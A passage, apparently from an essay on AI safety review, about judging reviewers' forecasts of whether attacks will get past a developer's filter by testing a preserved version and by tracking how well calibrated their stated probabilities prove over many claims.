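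If a reviewer predicts that attackers will get past the filter and Larkfield repairs it in time, the predicted failure never happens, and a good warning can look like a false alarm. Reviewers should therefore forecast how the version under review would perform, such as how many of 1,000 attacks would get past the March filter, and the testers should keep a copy of that version to test the forecast. When an incident occurs, the organiser should check whether the last review covered the claim that proved wrong, what evidence the reviewers had and how confident they were.

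It takes time to collect enough claims for these scores to mean much. A reviewer who gives each of 20 claims an 80 per cent chance of being true, and is right on 12, is probably overconfident. If the 80 per cent were accurate and the claims independent, a result that bad would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. Getting three out of five right would be almost no evidence either way. Reviewers who work for several developers could build a useful record much sooner, provided the developers let them publish it.
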